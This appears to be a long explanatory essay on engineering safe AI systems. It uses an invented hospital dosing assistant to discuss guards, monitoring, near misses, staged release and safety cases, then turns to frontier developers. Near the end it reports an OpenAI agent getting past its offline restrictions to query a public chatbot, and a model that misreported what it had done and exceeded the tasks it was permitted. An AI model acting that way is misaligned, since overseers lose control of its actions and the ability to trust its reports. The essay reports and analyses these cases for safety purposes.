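Because guards have these limits, developers have to decide how far to rely on them and how far to rely on the learned part itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach the dependability perspective and the second the trustworthiness perspective, and both have drawbacks.

Relying on guards reduces performance. A cautious guard interrupts actions that would have been safe, and the main system has to allow for this. For example, a car may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brakes. The extra parts also make the system more complicated and can introduce faults of their own.

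Relying on the learned part keeps more of the performance but requires evidence that is hard to get. Developers need training data that cover the hazards well, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that other AI systems often label such data because there is so much of it. Developers also have to renew the evidence whenever they retrain the model.

Most real systems need some of both. The dosing assistant is well suited to guards, because a dose is a number, the limits are mostly known and a pharmacist can usually take over. A self-driving car in city traffic has to rely more on its learned perception, so its developer can justify only weaker claims.

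### Choosing the safeguards in order

A developer can reduce its dependence on assumptions about independence by making four choices in the following order.

1. Limit what the learned part is allowed to do. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting it like a software account that nobody trusts. Other software has to enforce the restrictions, so that the agent cannot waive them. Suppose that patients with failing kidneys receive 2% of the dosing assistant's orders but account for 40% of its harmful errors. Sending those patients to pharmacists would remove 146 of the 365 errors, before counting the pharmacists' own. At 20 orders an hour, it would take them 100 hours of work a day.

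2. Choose an output that something else can check. The assistant should give a dose in milligrams, along with the weight, kidney result and previous dose it used. A program can compare these with the patient's record and repeat the calculation. It could do very little with the advice "reduce the dose slightly".

3. Add a guard that differs in kind, with its own method and its own information. One possibility is a formula for how fast the body clears the drug, using the ward's record of doses actually given. A second language model that reads the same doctor's note is a much weaker choice, because an error in the note can mislead both. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) illustrates the difference with a simulation in which two of three reviewers had to approve an action. When the evidence they shared was faulty, they approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time. Changing the reviewers'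 models reduced this only to 96.8%, whereas giving them separate evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The exact figures follow from how the researchers programmed the simulation, but the advice to separate the evidence is sensible.

4. Measure how often the components fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. The dosing assistant has a similar difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than 1% of the model's errors, the developer needs about 300 real errors, all of them caught. At one error in 100,000 orders, that takes 30 million orders, as many as testing the whole system directly.

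A serious flaw in the guard shows up much sooner. If the guard misses 20% of the model's errors, it has only about a 1% chance of catching all of the first 20, and 20 errors take about 20 days of full traffic to collect. The developer can look for these errors in shadow mode. If the guard catches only 16 of the 20, the best estimate is 73 seriously harmful orders a year, and the developer should go back to the first step.

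## Monitoring the system in use and stopping it in time

The proof about the invented dosing check assumes that every order passes through the check, and the test of 30 million orders assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test. Either assumption can become false after release, even if the software doesn't change. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that a system's surroundings can shift over time into conditions that nobody considered during design. Monitoring lets a developer detect such changes, preferably before they harm a patient.

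### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A monitor can watch the cases that come in, the orders that go out, or what happens to patients afterwards.

Input monitoring looks for drift, a change in the mix of cases. The simplest method is to count cases of each kind. If 2% of orders are for patients with failing kidneys, the assistant will receive about 2,000 such orders a day, and that number will typically vary by about 44 in either direction by chance. A much larger change suggests that the patients are no longer like those in the test. For text or images, Pan and colleagues suggest looking for changes in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent its inputs.

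A developer can also look for individual unfamiliar orders by measuring how far each order's embedding lies from those in the training data. If the assistant sends the most distant 1% to pharmacists, they have 1,000 extra orders to review each day. At 20 orders an hour, that takes 50 hours of work, and most of those orders will be harmless.

Neither method detects when the right answer changes. If a new study shows that the safe dose of a drug is half what was believed, the same kinds of patients will keep arriving and the assistant will keep giving them the old dose, so somebody has to follow the medical literature. Changes in the system itself are easier to detect. The developer can run a fixed set of cases with known answers every day, and a different answer may reveal, for example, that a supplier has updated the model without saying so.

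Output monitoring checks orders and actions, both individually and in sequence. A program that added up each patient's doses over a day would have caught the two orders that together gave a patient 500 mg. Pan and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents, because steps that are ordinary individually can together fall outside the authorised task.

Outcome monitoring is the most direct way to measure harm to patients, for example by counting those who need an antidote within a day of a dose. But it is also the slowest kind of monitoring, and patients are harmed for many reasons besides a wrong order.

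In each case the developer has to choose between missing problems and raising false alarms. These invented examples assume full traffic of 100,000 orders a day.

| What changes | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: patients with failing kidneys rise from 2% to 2.1% of orders | Alarm at 2,089 a day: notices in 1.7 days on average, one false alarm every 44 days | Alarm at 2,133 a day: notices in 4.3 days, one false alarm every two years |
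| Outputs: ten orders a day are dangerous in combination with earlier ones | Catches 9 of the 10, with 1,000 false alarms a day | Catches 7 of the 10, with 100 false alarms a day |
| Outcomes: patients who need an antidote rise from 20 to 30 a day | Alarm at 30 a day: notices in 1.9 days, one false alarm every 46 days | Alarm at 35 a day: notices in 4.9 days, one false alarm about every two years |

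At the sensitive setting, more than 99% of the output alarms are false, and staff may soon stop reading them. Adding monitors increases the number of false alarms. A developer who watches 100 counts at the strict input setting will get one about once a week. The calculation also assumes every day is alike, but hospitals are busier on some days than others, so a real monitor would have to compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

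### Near misses as early warnings

Serious harm is too rare to be a good alarm signal, especially in a small trial. Suppose the developer tries a new version of the assistant on 1,000 orders a day, and one order in 10,000 now does serious harm. That rate is a thousand times the target, but it produces on average only one harmful order every ten days. There is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first ten days, and the developer would have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

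Near misses, orders that could have done serious harm but did not, are much more common than orders that do. If one order in 100 is a near miss, the trial produces ten a day. Suppose five a day is normal. An alarm that goes off at 12 near misses in a day would detect the rise in 3.3 days on average and give about two false alarms a year. In that time, the expected number of seriously harmful orders is only about a third of one.

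Engineers call measures like this safety performance indicators. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as checks on the lesser claims that support a critical one. For example, the critical claim that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians might rest on the lesser claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car keeps coming closer than that, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does so too often, something is probably wrong with the design or with the argument that it is safe. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

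An indicator is useful only while it rises and falls with the harm. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant on all the near misses that pharmacists reported, and near misses fall from ten a day to one. The orders that harmed patients were the ones nobody noticed in time, so they may be missing from the training examples and may be as common as before.

Counts that depend on people can also fall because the people have changed. If pharmacists come to trust the assistant and correct fewer of its orders, the assistant will appear to have improved. Hiding known bad orders among the real ones, as in the test of the automated judge, would show whether the pharmacists were catching fewer errors. After any serious harm, somebody should check whether the indicators had given a warning. If they hadn't, the developer needs different indicators.

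### Recording failures and checking repairs

An alarm is of little use unless somebody repairs what caused it. Engineers organise this work in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Suppose the dosing assistant issues duplicate orders, one of the failures listed in its hazard analysis. The team records 40 in 2 million orders and traces them to late replies from the hospital's computer. They add order numbers, the control listed in the analysis, then repeat the affected tests and release the new version. The next million orders contain five duplicates. At the old rate there would have been about 20, and the chance of five or fewer would have been less than one in 10,000. So the repair almost certainly helped, but some duplicates must have another cause.

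When a series of such repairs keeps lowering the failure rate, engineers call this reliability growth. Pan and colleagues count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair. They also want each record to include the version, the tools, any human intervention and the severity, so that somebody can compare the failure rate before and after a repair.

This comparison works only for common failures. If a fault had killed one patient in ten million orders, there would be a 37% chance of no deaths in the next ten million even if the repair had done nothing. For rare failures, the team has to recreate the conditions that led to the failure and test the repair under them.

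The team needed the number of orders to calculate either rate of duplicates. Pan and colleagues use records that four companies filed in California between December 2017 and November 2019 to show why such denominators matter. The companies had to report every disengagement, that is, every time a test car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month | Trend distinguishable from zero? |
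|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

By count alone, Waymo looks worst. Per mile it was the best of the four, with about a seventh of Zoox's rate.

The failures also came in clusters. A building site on a busy route might make the same cars disengage ten times in a week, which is weaker evidence about the software than ten unrelated disengagements would be. If disengagements were independent, the variance of the monthly counts would be about equal to their mean. It was about twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Correcting for this clustering reduces Waymo's results from weak evidence of improvement to a change that could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right course was to keep monitoring.

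These figures are far too old to be evidence about today's cars. Disengagements were never a very good indicator of safety either, because the count left out cases where a car did something dangerous and its driver failed to react.

### Repairs while the fleet stays in use

Aircraft often keep flying while engineers look for the cause of a software failure. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated how much this matters. Suppose the software contains N dangerous faults. Each time one of them causes a failure, engineers have a probability p of diagnosing it and repairing it correctly. If p is 0.5, they have a 50% chance of removing the fault after one failure, a 25% chance of removing it after exactly two, and so on, which averages 1/p failures. If the whole fleet stays on the ground during every repair, the expected number of failures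 over its lifetime is therefore at most

N / p

If each failure leads to an accident with probability a, the expected number of accidents is at most N × a / p.

This limit does not depend on how often the software fails, because a fault that causes frequent failures soon gets repaired, and one that rarely causes them does little harm before it is repaired.

In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, which causes a failure every 10,000 hours. Engineers have a 10% chance of repairing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. This limits the expected total to 10 failures and 0.01 accidents. The limit is higher if each repair takes three months and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime. With ten new units entering service every month, the first ten failures take about seven months, and the larger fleet has about 11 more in the next three. The limit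 is then 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Without any repairs, the same fleet would have nearly 800 failures in five years.

Bishop estimates that repairs reduce the accident rate roughly 100-fold. He seems to have used twice as many flying hours as his formula gives, so the reduction is closer to 40-fold. By comparison, making the software 100 times more reliable at the start reduced the accident rate only about fourfold.

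In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016), a mailing list discussion, Bishop said that this argument holds only if something else in the system usually prevents a disaster when the software fails, there are few dangerous faults, and repairs have a good chance of working. His model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults.

The hand-written dosing check could meet these conditions, but the neural network probably doesn't. It may have many ways to fail, and retraining it to remove one can create others. If each successful repair introduces r new dangerous faults on average, the limit becomes N / (p(1 − r)). The limit doubles if r is 0.5, and there is no limit if r is 1. Nobody has a good way to measure r for a network when retraining changes all its weights at once.

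Early users could face a higher risk, as with bootstrapping. Bishop acknowledges that regulators did not accept this kind of argument in 2013. He suggested using it to support a main argument, such as a claim that the critical parts contain no faults.

The model helps explain why aviation takes small failures seriously. Airlines have to report incidents as well as accidents, and investigators look for the cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can then order corrections or workarounds. Designers must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a fault often leads to a lesser failure first.

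In extreme cases, the regulator grounds the fleet. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, and the FAA then grounded the fleet until late 2020. Keeping a fleet in use is reasonable only when something reliably prevents the next failure from causing an accident.

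### People as monitors

A pharmacist who reviews the assistant's orders is also a monitor, and she can review only so many orders and makes mistakes. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, inspectors of American hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before the patient gets the drug, except when waiting could do harm. The pharmacist considers the dose, route, frequency and duration, and the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs. If she reviews 20 orders an hour, she has three minutes for each.

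Pharmacists make mistakes too. *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* surveyed pharmacists in Nebraska and found that a third had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. The pharmacists attributed most of the problems to workload, which made them rush their checks.

A good assistant also makes the reviewer's job harder, because it is difficult to stay alert for errors that are very rare. If one order in a million does serious harm, a pharmacist who reviews 20 an hour will see such an order about once every 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work.

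People also tend to accept a machine's output, and psychologists call this automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured errors of commission. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

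An effect of that size would make the dosing assistant miss its safety target. Without review, 36.5 seriously harmful orders a year get past the hand-written check. Pharmacists who caught 90% of them would reduce that to 3.65, which meets the target. If they caught only 45.5%, like the very experienced radiologists, about 20 would remain.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public dropped their own answer for incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at the US Military Academy at 3.9%. The effect may have been smaller partly because these participants had already answered when they saw the advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task.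 The evidence was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did something like their real job.

The radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts doing a familiar task, but the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Nobody can apply figures from these experiments to pharmacists, though a hospital can collect its own figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to count how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

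One way to make a review more than a formality is to ask the reviewer to decide before she sees the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. This takes longer, so a hospital would have to reserve it for the riskiest orders. If it doubled the time per order, reviewing only the orders for patients with failing kidneys would take 200 hours of work a day.

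Correcting the system should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a pharmacist can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the hospital is encouraging the pharmacist to approve orders even when they are wrong.

Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. They seem to help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, "300 mg, because her last blood level was 4 and she received 200 mg at 8:00" gives a pharmacist two facts to look up, while a fluent paragraph about the patient's general condition mainly gives the pharmacist a reason to agree.

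Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that a human in the loop is not always a meaningful safeguard, because nobody can sift through the thousands of data points behind some AI outputs. Rueß and Burton note that speed can also make human oversight impractical. An emergency braking system has to act faster than a driver can react, so it cannot hand the decision back to her.

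### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and an automatic monitor can check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. OpenAI bases this mostly on tests designed to provoke the problem, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often. The company still calls for ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning. It regards training models to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It monitors all outside use of Astra that involves software tools.

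A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of how it reached an answer. Pan and colleagues warn that the model may produce a fluent but inaccurate explanation afterwards. They would give more weight to its actions, and have every tool call, password request and outgoing message pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot switch off.

### Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

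Bishop's model gives a reason to start small, because fewer failures occur while engineers are working on a repair if use grows slowly during a trial period. Suppose the dosing assistant's new version seriously harms one patient per 10,000 orders, and nobody notices for 30 days.

| Stage | Orders a day | Seriously harmful orders in 30 days | Limit that a clean 30-day record would support |
|---|---|---|---|
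| Trial | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expansion | 10,000 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Full use | 100,000 | 300 | 1 in a million |

None of these stages is long enough to show that the assistant meets its target of one in ten million. But a trial can expose a very bad version while it is treating only a few patients.

The developer should decide in advance what will stop the trial. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to a familiar kind of test and decided the test did not need to be stopped. People who have to decide on the spot can usually find a harmless explanation for an alarm, and stopping has an obvious drawback.

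The threshold for stopping the assistant has to differ between the trial and full use. In the trial, one seriously harmful order should be enough to stop it. If the assistant met its target, the chance of any such order among 30,000 would be only 0.3%, so the developer would rarely stop a good version by mistake. In full use, the same rule would stop the assistant about every hundred days even if it exactly met its target. Stopping it only after three such orders in a calendar month would reduce these mistaken stops to about one in 23 years.

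Pan and colleagues recommend responding to alarms more strongly as the risk becomes more severe, from keeping more detailed logs to pausing, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action or isolating the system. In the trial, 12 near misses in a day might mean that no new hospitals join until somebody has found the cause.

Stopping the system also requires a fallback. The previous version is the obvious choice, but it may not work with a dose table or record format that has changed since. Knight Capital's engineers increased the firm's losses by removing new code from servers that were working properly. A developer should therefore rehearse the rollback before release. A rollback does not undo orders already issued, so the hospitals also need a list of the patients they were for. If the previous version has the same fault, the pharmacists have to take over, which is not possible in a hospital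 that has let most of them go.

After a rollback or any other change, somebody has to work out which evidence still applies. A new model invalidates the whole test record. A new dose table may leave the proof of the check intact, because the proof doesn't depend on the specific numbers, but the tests used the old table. A new hospital may have patients unlike those in the test, and cutting the number of pharmacists changes the review that the safety claim relied on. Some AI systems may eventually modify themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system keeps as a new version that needs its own tests and, if the change is important, a person's approval.

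### Reporting serious incidents

Developers and hospitals may also have a legal duty to report incidents to the authorities. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their medical device may have caused, and hospitals have ten working days to report such a death. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, it will allow at most 15 days to report a serious incident involving one, or ten if somebody has died. A 2025 California law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

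These deadlines are too long to protect the next patient. The dosing assistant issues 1.5 million orders in 15 days, so the developer has to warn the other hospitals long before its report to the regulator is due. Reports to the regulator are more useful for finding causes that several developers share. As with the disengagements, a count is not enough, so a report of two deaths should also give the software version and the number of orders that version had issued.

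## Writing and judging the safety case

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use the dosing assistant. The developer has sent a proof, a test report, a description of the guards and a monitoring plan. Each deals with part of the risk, but somebody still has to explain why together they justify putting the assistant on the wards. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

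*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases suit regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the company explains how it meets it, instead of following a fixed list of rules. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now write them too.

A safety case begins with one main claim. The writers divide it into subclaims small enough to support with evidence, such as a proof or a test record. They must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases because it gives no argument linking its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Finally, the writers list their assumptions and any defeaters, which are reasons the argument may be wrong.

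### A case for the dosing assistant

The invented case below has seven lines. A real one would attach a long document to each.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| In 60 named hospitals, version 3.2 issues at most one seriously harmful order in ten million | The six claims below | Those claims cover every serious hazard |
| The developer has found the important hazards | FMEA, STPA and near misses from a trial | The analysts' drawing matches how the hospitals work |
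| No order exceeds the maximum in the dose table | Proof of the hand-written check | Every order passes through the check, and the recorded weight is right |
| A second guard catches most harmful orders below the maximum | It caught 19 of the model's first 20 real errors | Later errors resemble those 20 |
| The whole system meets the target | One harmful order among 47.4 million in shadow mode | The judge misses none, and real use resembles shadow mode |
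| Staff would stop a faulty version before it harmed many patients | Alarms, a stopping rule and a rehearsed rollback | Enough pharmacists are on duty to take over |
| The evidence still applies | A list of changes that cancel it | The hospitals report every such change |

A reviewer could challenge the claim that real use resembles shadow mode. In shadow mode, every record the assistant reads contains doses that a clinician chose, whereas in real use it would read the results of its own earlier orders. If it tended to order slightly too much, each dose could raise the starting point for the next, and the shadow test would never reveal this.

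The developer first works out how much the objection matters. Suppose 60% of orders adjust an earlier dose. The shadow test is then good evidence only for the other 40%, or about 19 million orders. Even if none of those did harm, they would support a limit of only about one in 6.3 million, and that limit would not apply to the adjustments.

The developer then looks for the problem directly by simulating patients for two weeks at a time and feeding the assistant's own doses back into their records. In some of these patients the dose creeps up for several days, so the developer adds a rule that blocks any order that would raise the estimated amount of the drug in the patient's body above a limit.

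This changes the system, so somebody has to decide whether the old test still counts. It partly does, because the new rule can only block orders. On the same records, the new version cannot issue a harmful order that the old one did not. But blocking an order can also harm a patient, and the old test provides no evidence about delays the new rule causes.

Some doubt remains, because simulated patients are simpler than real ones. The developer could narrow the main claim, for example by having pharmacists review the third and all later adjustments until a trial has produced enough evidence. Or it could record the doubt and leave the decision to whoever accepts the risk. Either way, it should keep the objection on record even if the simulation now looks fine, because the next reviewer needs to know that the answer depends on a simulation.

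### Doubt about the argument itself

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small probability is only as trustworthy as the argument that produced it. They were writing about calculations of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a disaster. Such a calculation can rest on a wrong theory, an unsuitable model or an arithmetic error. In 1954, for example, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

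Allowing for such mistakes gives

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

where "sound" means that the argument is correct. Suppose the dosing assistant's safety case supports a rate of one seriously harmful order in ten million, and the hospitals are 99% confident in it. If the argument is wrong, they expect one in 100,000. The overall rate is then

0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100,000 ≈ 2 in 10 million

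At full traffic this is about 7.3 seriously harmful orders a year, twice the target. The 1% doubt accounts for 3.65 of them, which would use up the whole allowance even if the safety case supported a rate of zero.

More tests of the same kind would therefore help the hospitals little. If an independent review raised their confidence in the argument to 99.9%, the expected number would fall to about 4.0. A backup that held the rate to one in a million even when the argument was wrong would reduce it by about as much. With both, the expected number would be 3.68, still slightly over the target, because when a case only just supports one in ten million, any doubt about the argument puts the number over.

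These probabilities are hard to estimate. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the rate "if unsound" should be the rate the hospitals would expect without the argument, which is not necessarily disastrous. Confidence in the argument is even harder to estimate, but the record of similar cases provides some evidence. If reviewers later found serious flaws in 5 of a company's 50 earlier safety cases, 99% confidence in the next one would need a special justification. Conservative Bayesian inference splits the confidence behind a test record in a similar way.

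Two separate arguments for the same claim can reduce doubt about it. If each had a 1% chance of being unsound and the two were independent, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in 10,000. But arguments, like components, can have common-cause failures. The proof of the dosing check and the automated judge in the shadow test might use the same dose table, so a mistake in the table could undermine both.

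### Accepting the risk that remains

Once the writers have made their best argument, the risk owner must either accept the residual risk or pay for more safeguards. Britain's usual standard is that the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may decline a further safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. English courts stated this principle in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a fall of rock.

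Meeting the target is therefore not enough under ALARP. Suppose the dosing assistant meets it exactly, and the hospitals value preventing one death or lasting injury at $5 million. If a second blood test before large increases in dose would cost $4 million a year and prevent one such injury a year, the hospitals should clearly pay for it.

Whether to have pharmacists review every order is a harder decision. It would take about 1.8 million hours of work a year, or $146 million at $80 an hour. If the pharmacists caught 90% of the 3.65 harmful orders, each injury prevented would cost about $44 million, nearly nine times the value the hospitals put on it. British law sets no fixed ratio for "grossly disproportionate", so a risk owner could refuse if they set the limit at five times the value, but would have to hire the pharmacists if they set it at ten. The safety case should include this calculation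 so that others can challenge it.

Feakins and colleagues also note that an existential catastrophe caused by an AI system seems infinitely severe, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, so under ALARP a developer could never stop adding safeguards. The principle helps only once somebody has agreed to treat the harm as finite or has set a separate limit on its probability.

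Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no numerical threshold. Its wording on design looks stricter than ALARP because it mentions feasibility and not cost, but much will depend on who judges what is acceptable.

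An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the accident.

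Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the danger, but the people involved had missed it. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

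Nancy Leveson raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), where she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will mostly find reasons why it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods of certification.

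Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that writing safety cases harms AI developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They are right about the intention, but the Nimrod's safety case was also intended to do this and failed.

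One remedy is to have someone else argue that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", and some AI researchers have proposed that regulators review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Their objection is a fair warning about the name and the format, but it does not address Leveson's concern. A hospital could still pay someone outside the developer to look for defeaters.

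Bloomfield and Rushby have built this challenge into a method they call Assurance 2.0. The writers have to record and deal with each defeater, and they judge evidence by how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite. For example, a dosing assistant ten times safer than its target is about 18 times as likely to pass the test with 47.4 million orders as one that exactly meets the target. Six months without a complaint from hospital managers would be likely for either assistant, so it is weak evidence.

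Pan and colleagues would have the safety case itself list the changes that invalidate its evidence. An expiry date also helps, because wards can change even when nobody touches the software. After a year, somebody would have to check that the drawing of the system still matches what staff do. Renewing the case by changing only the date would repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod.

### Frontier developers

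Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have a much harder safety case to write than a hospital supplier, because their models have many more uses and nobody can list all the harms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that these companies should still be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

In the same year, Anthropic published sketches of what such arguments might look like. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

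Feakins and colleagues think much of the work since then has copied the name of the safety case without the substance. Their main criticism is that many of the published AI cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one step. An AI developer's case should also explain the choices made during development, such as those about training data, and continue until the company retires the model.

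Their own example is a diagram about two hazards: a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, so the example shows how to organise a case but not whether a developer could write a convincing one for a real model.

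OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, answers part of this criticism by moving the argument earlier. The company says it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

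The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the evidence OpenAI wants. Developers would attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to look for gaps, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and limit how often a model may detect that it is being tested. A serious alarm would automatically pause the training run. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

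An earlier incident shows why the automatic pause matters. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. A safety case that counted the alarm as evidence that the run would stop quickly would have been wrong.

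According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also ask for written objections before a run, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at forbidden behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which seems sensible for the same reason that hospitals should count near misses.

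By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Three decisions, and who checked them

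When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it claimed that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaved more as people intended. OpenAI based this on its own evaluations, including a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra separately and, Mint reports, found it more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

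Both results can be true, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a test of hacking, and the institute ran its test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. But a reader with only OpenAI's figures would not have known about this defeater.

A few weeks later OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between this improvement and its failings.

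This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the standard for release is right, because Jain described that standard in words and OpenAI did the measuring. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that a private developer should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In safety-case terms, OpenAI acted as risk owner for a risk that would have fallen largely on other people.

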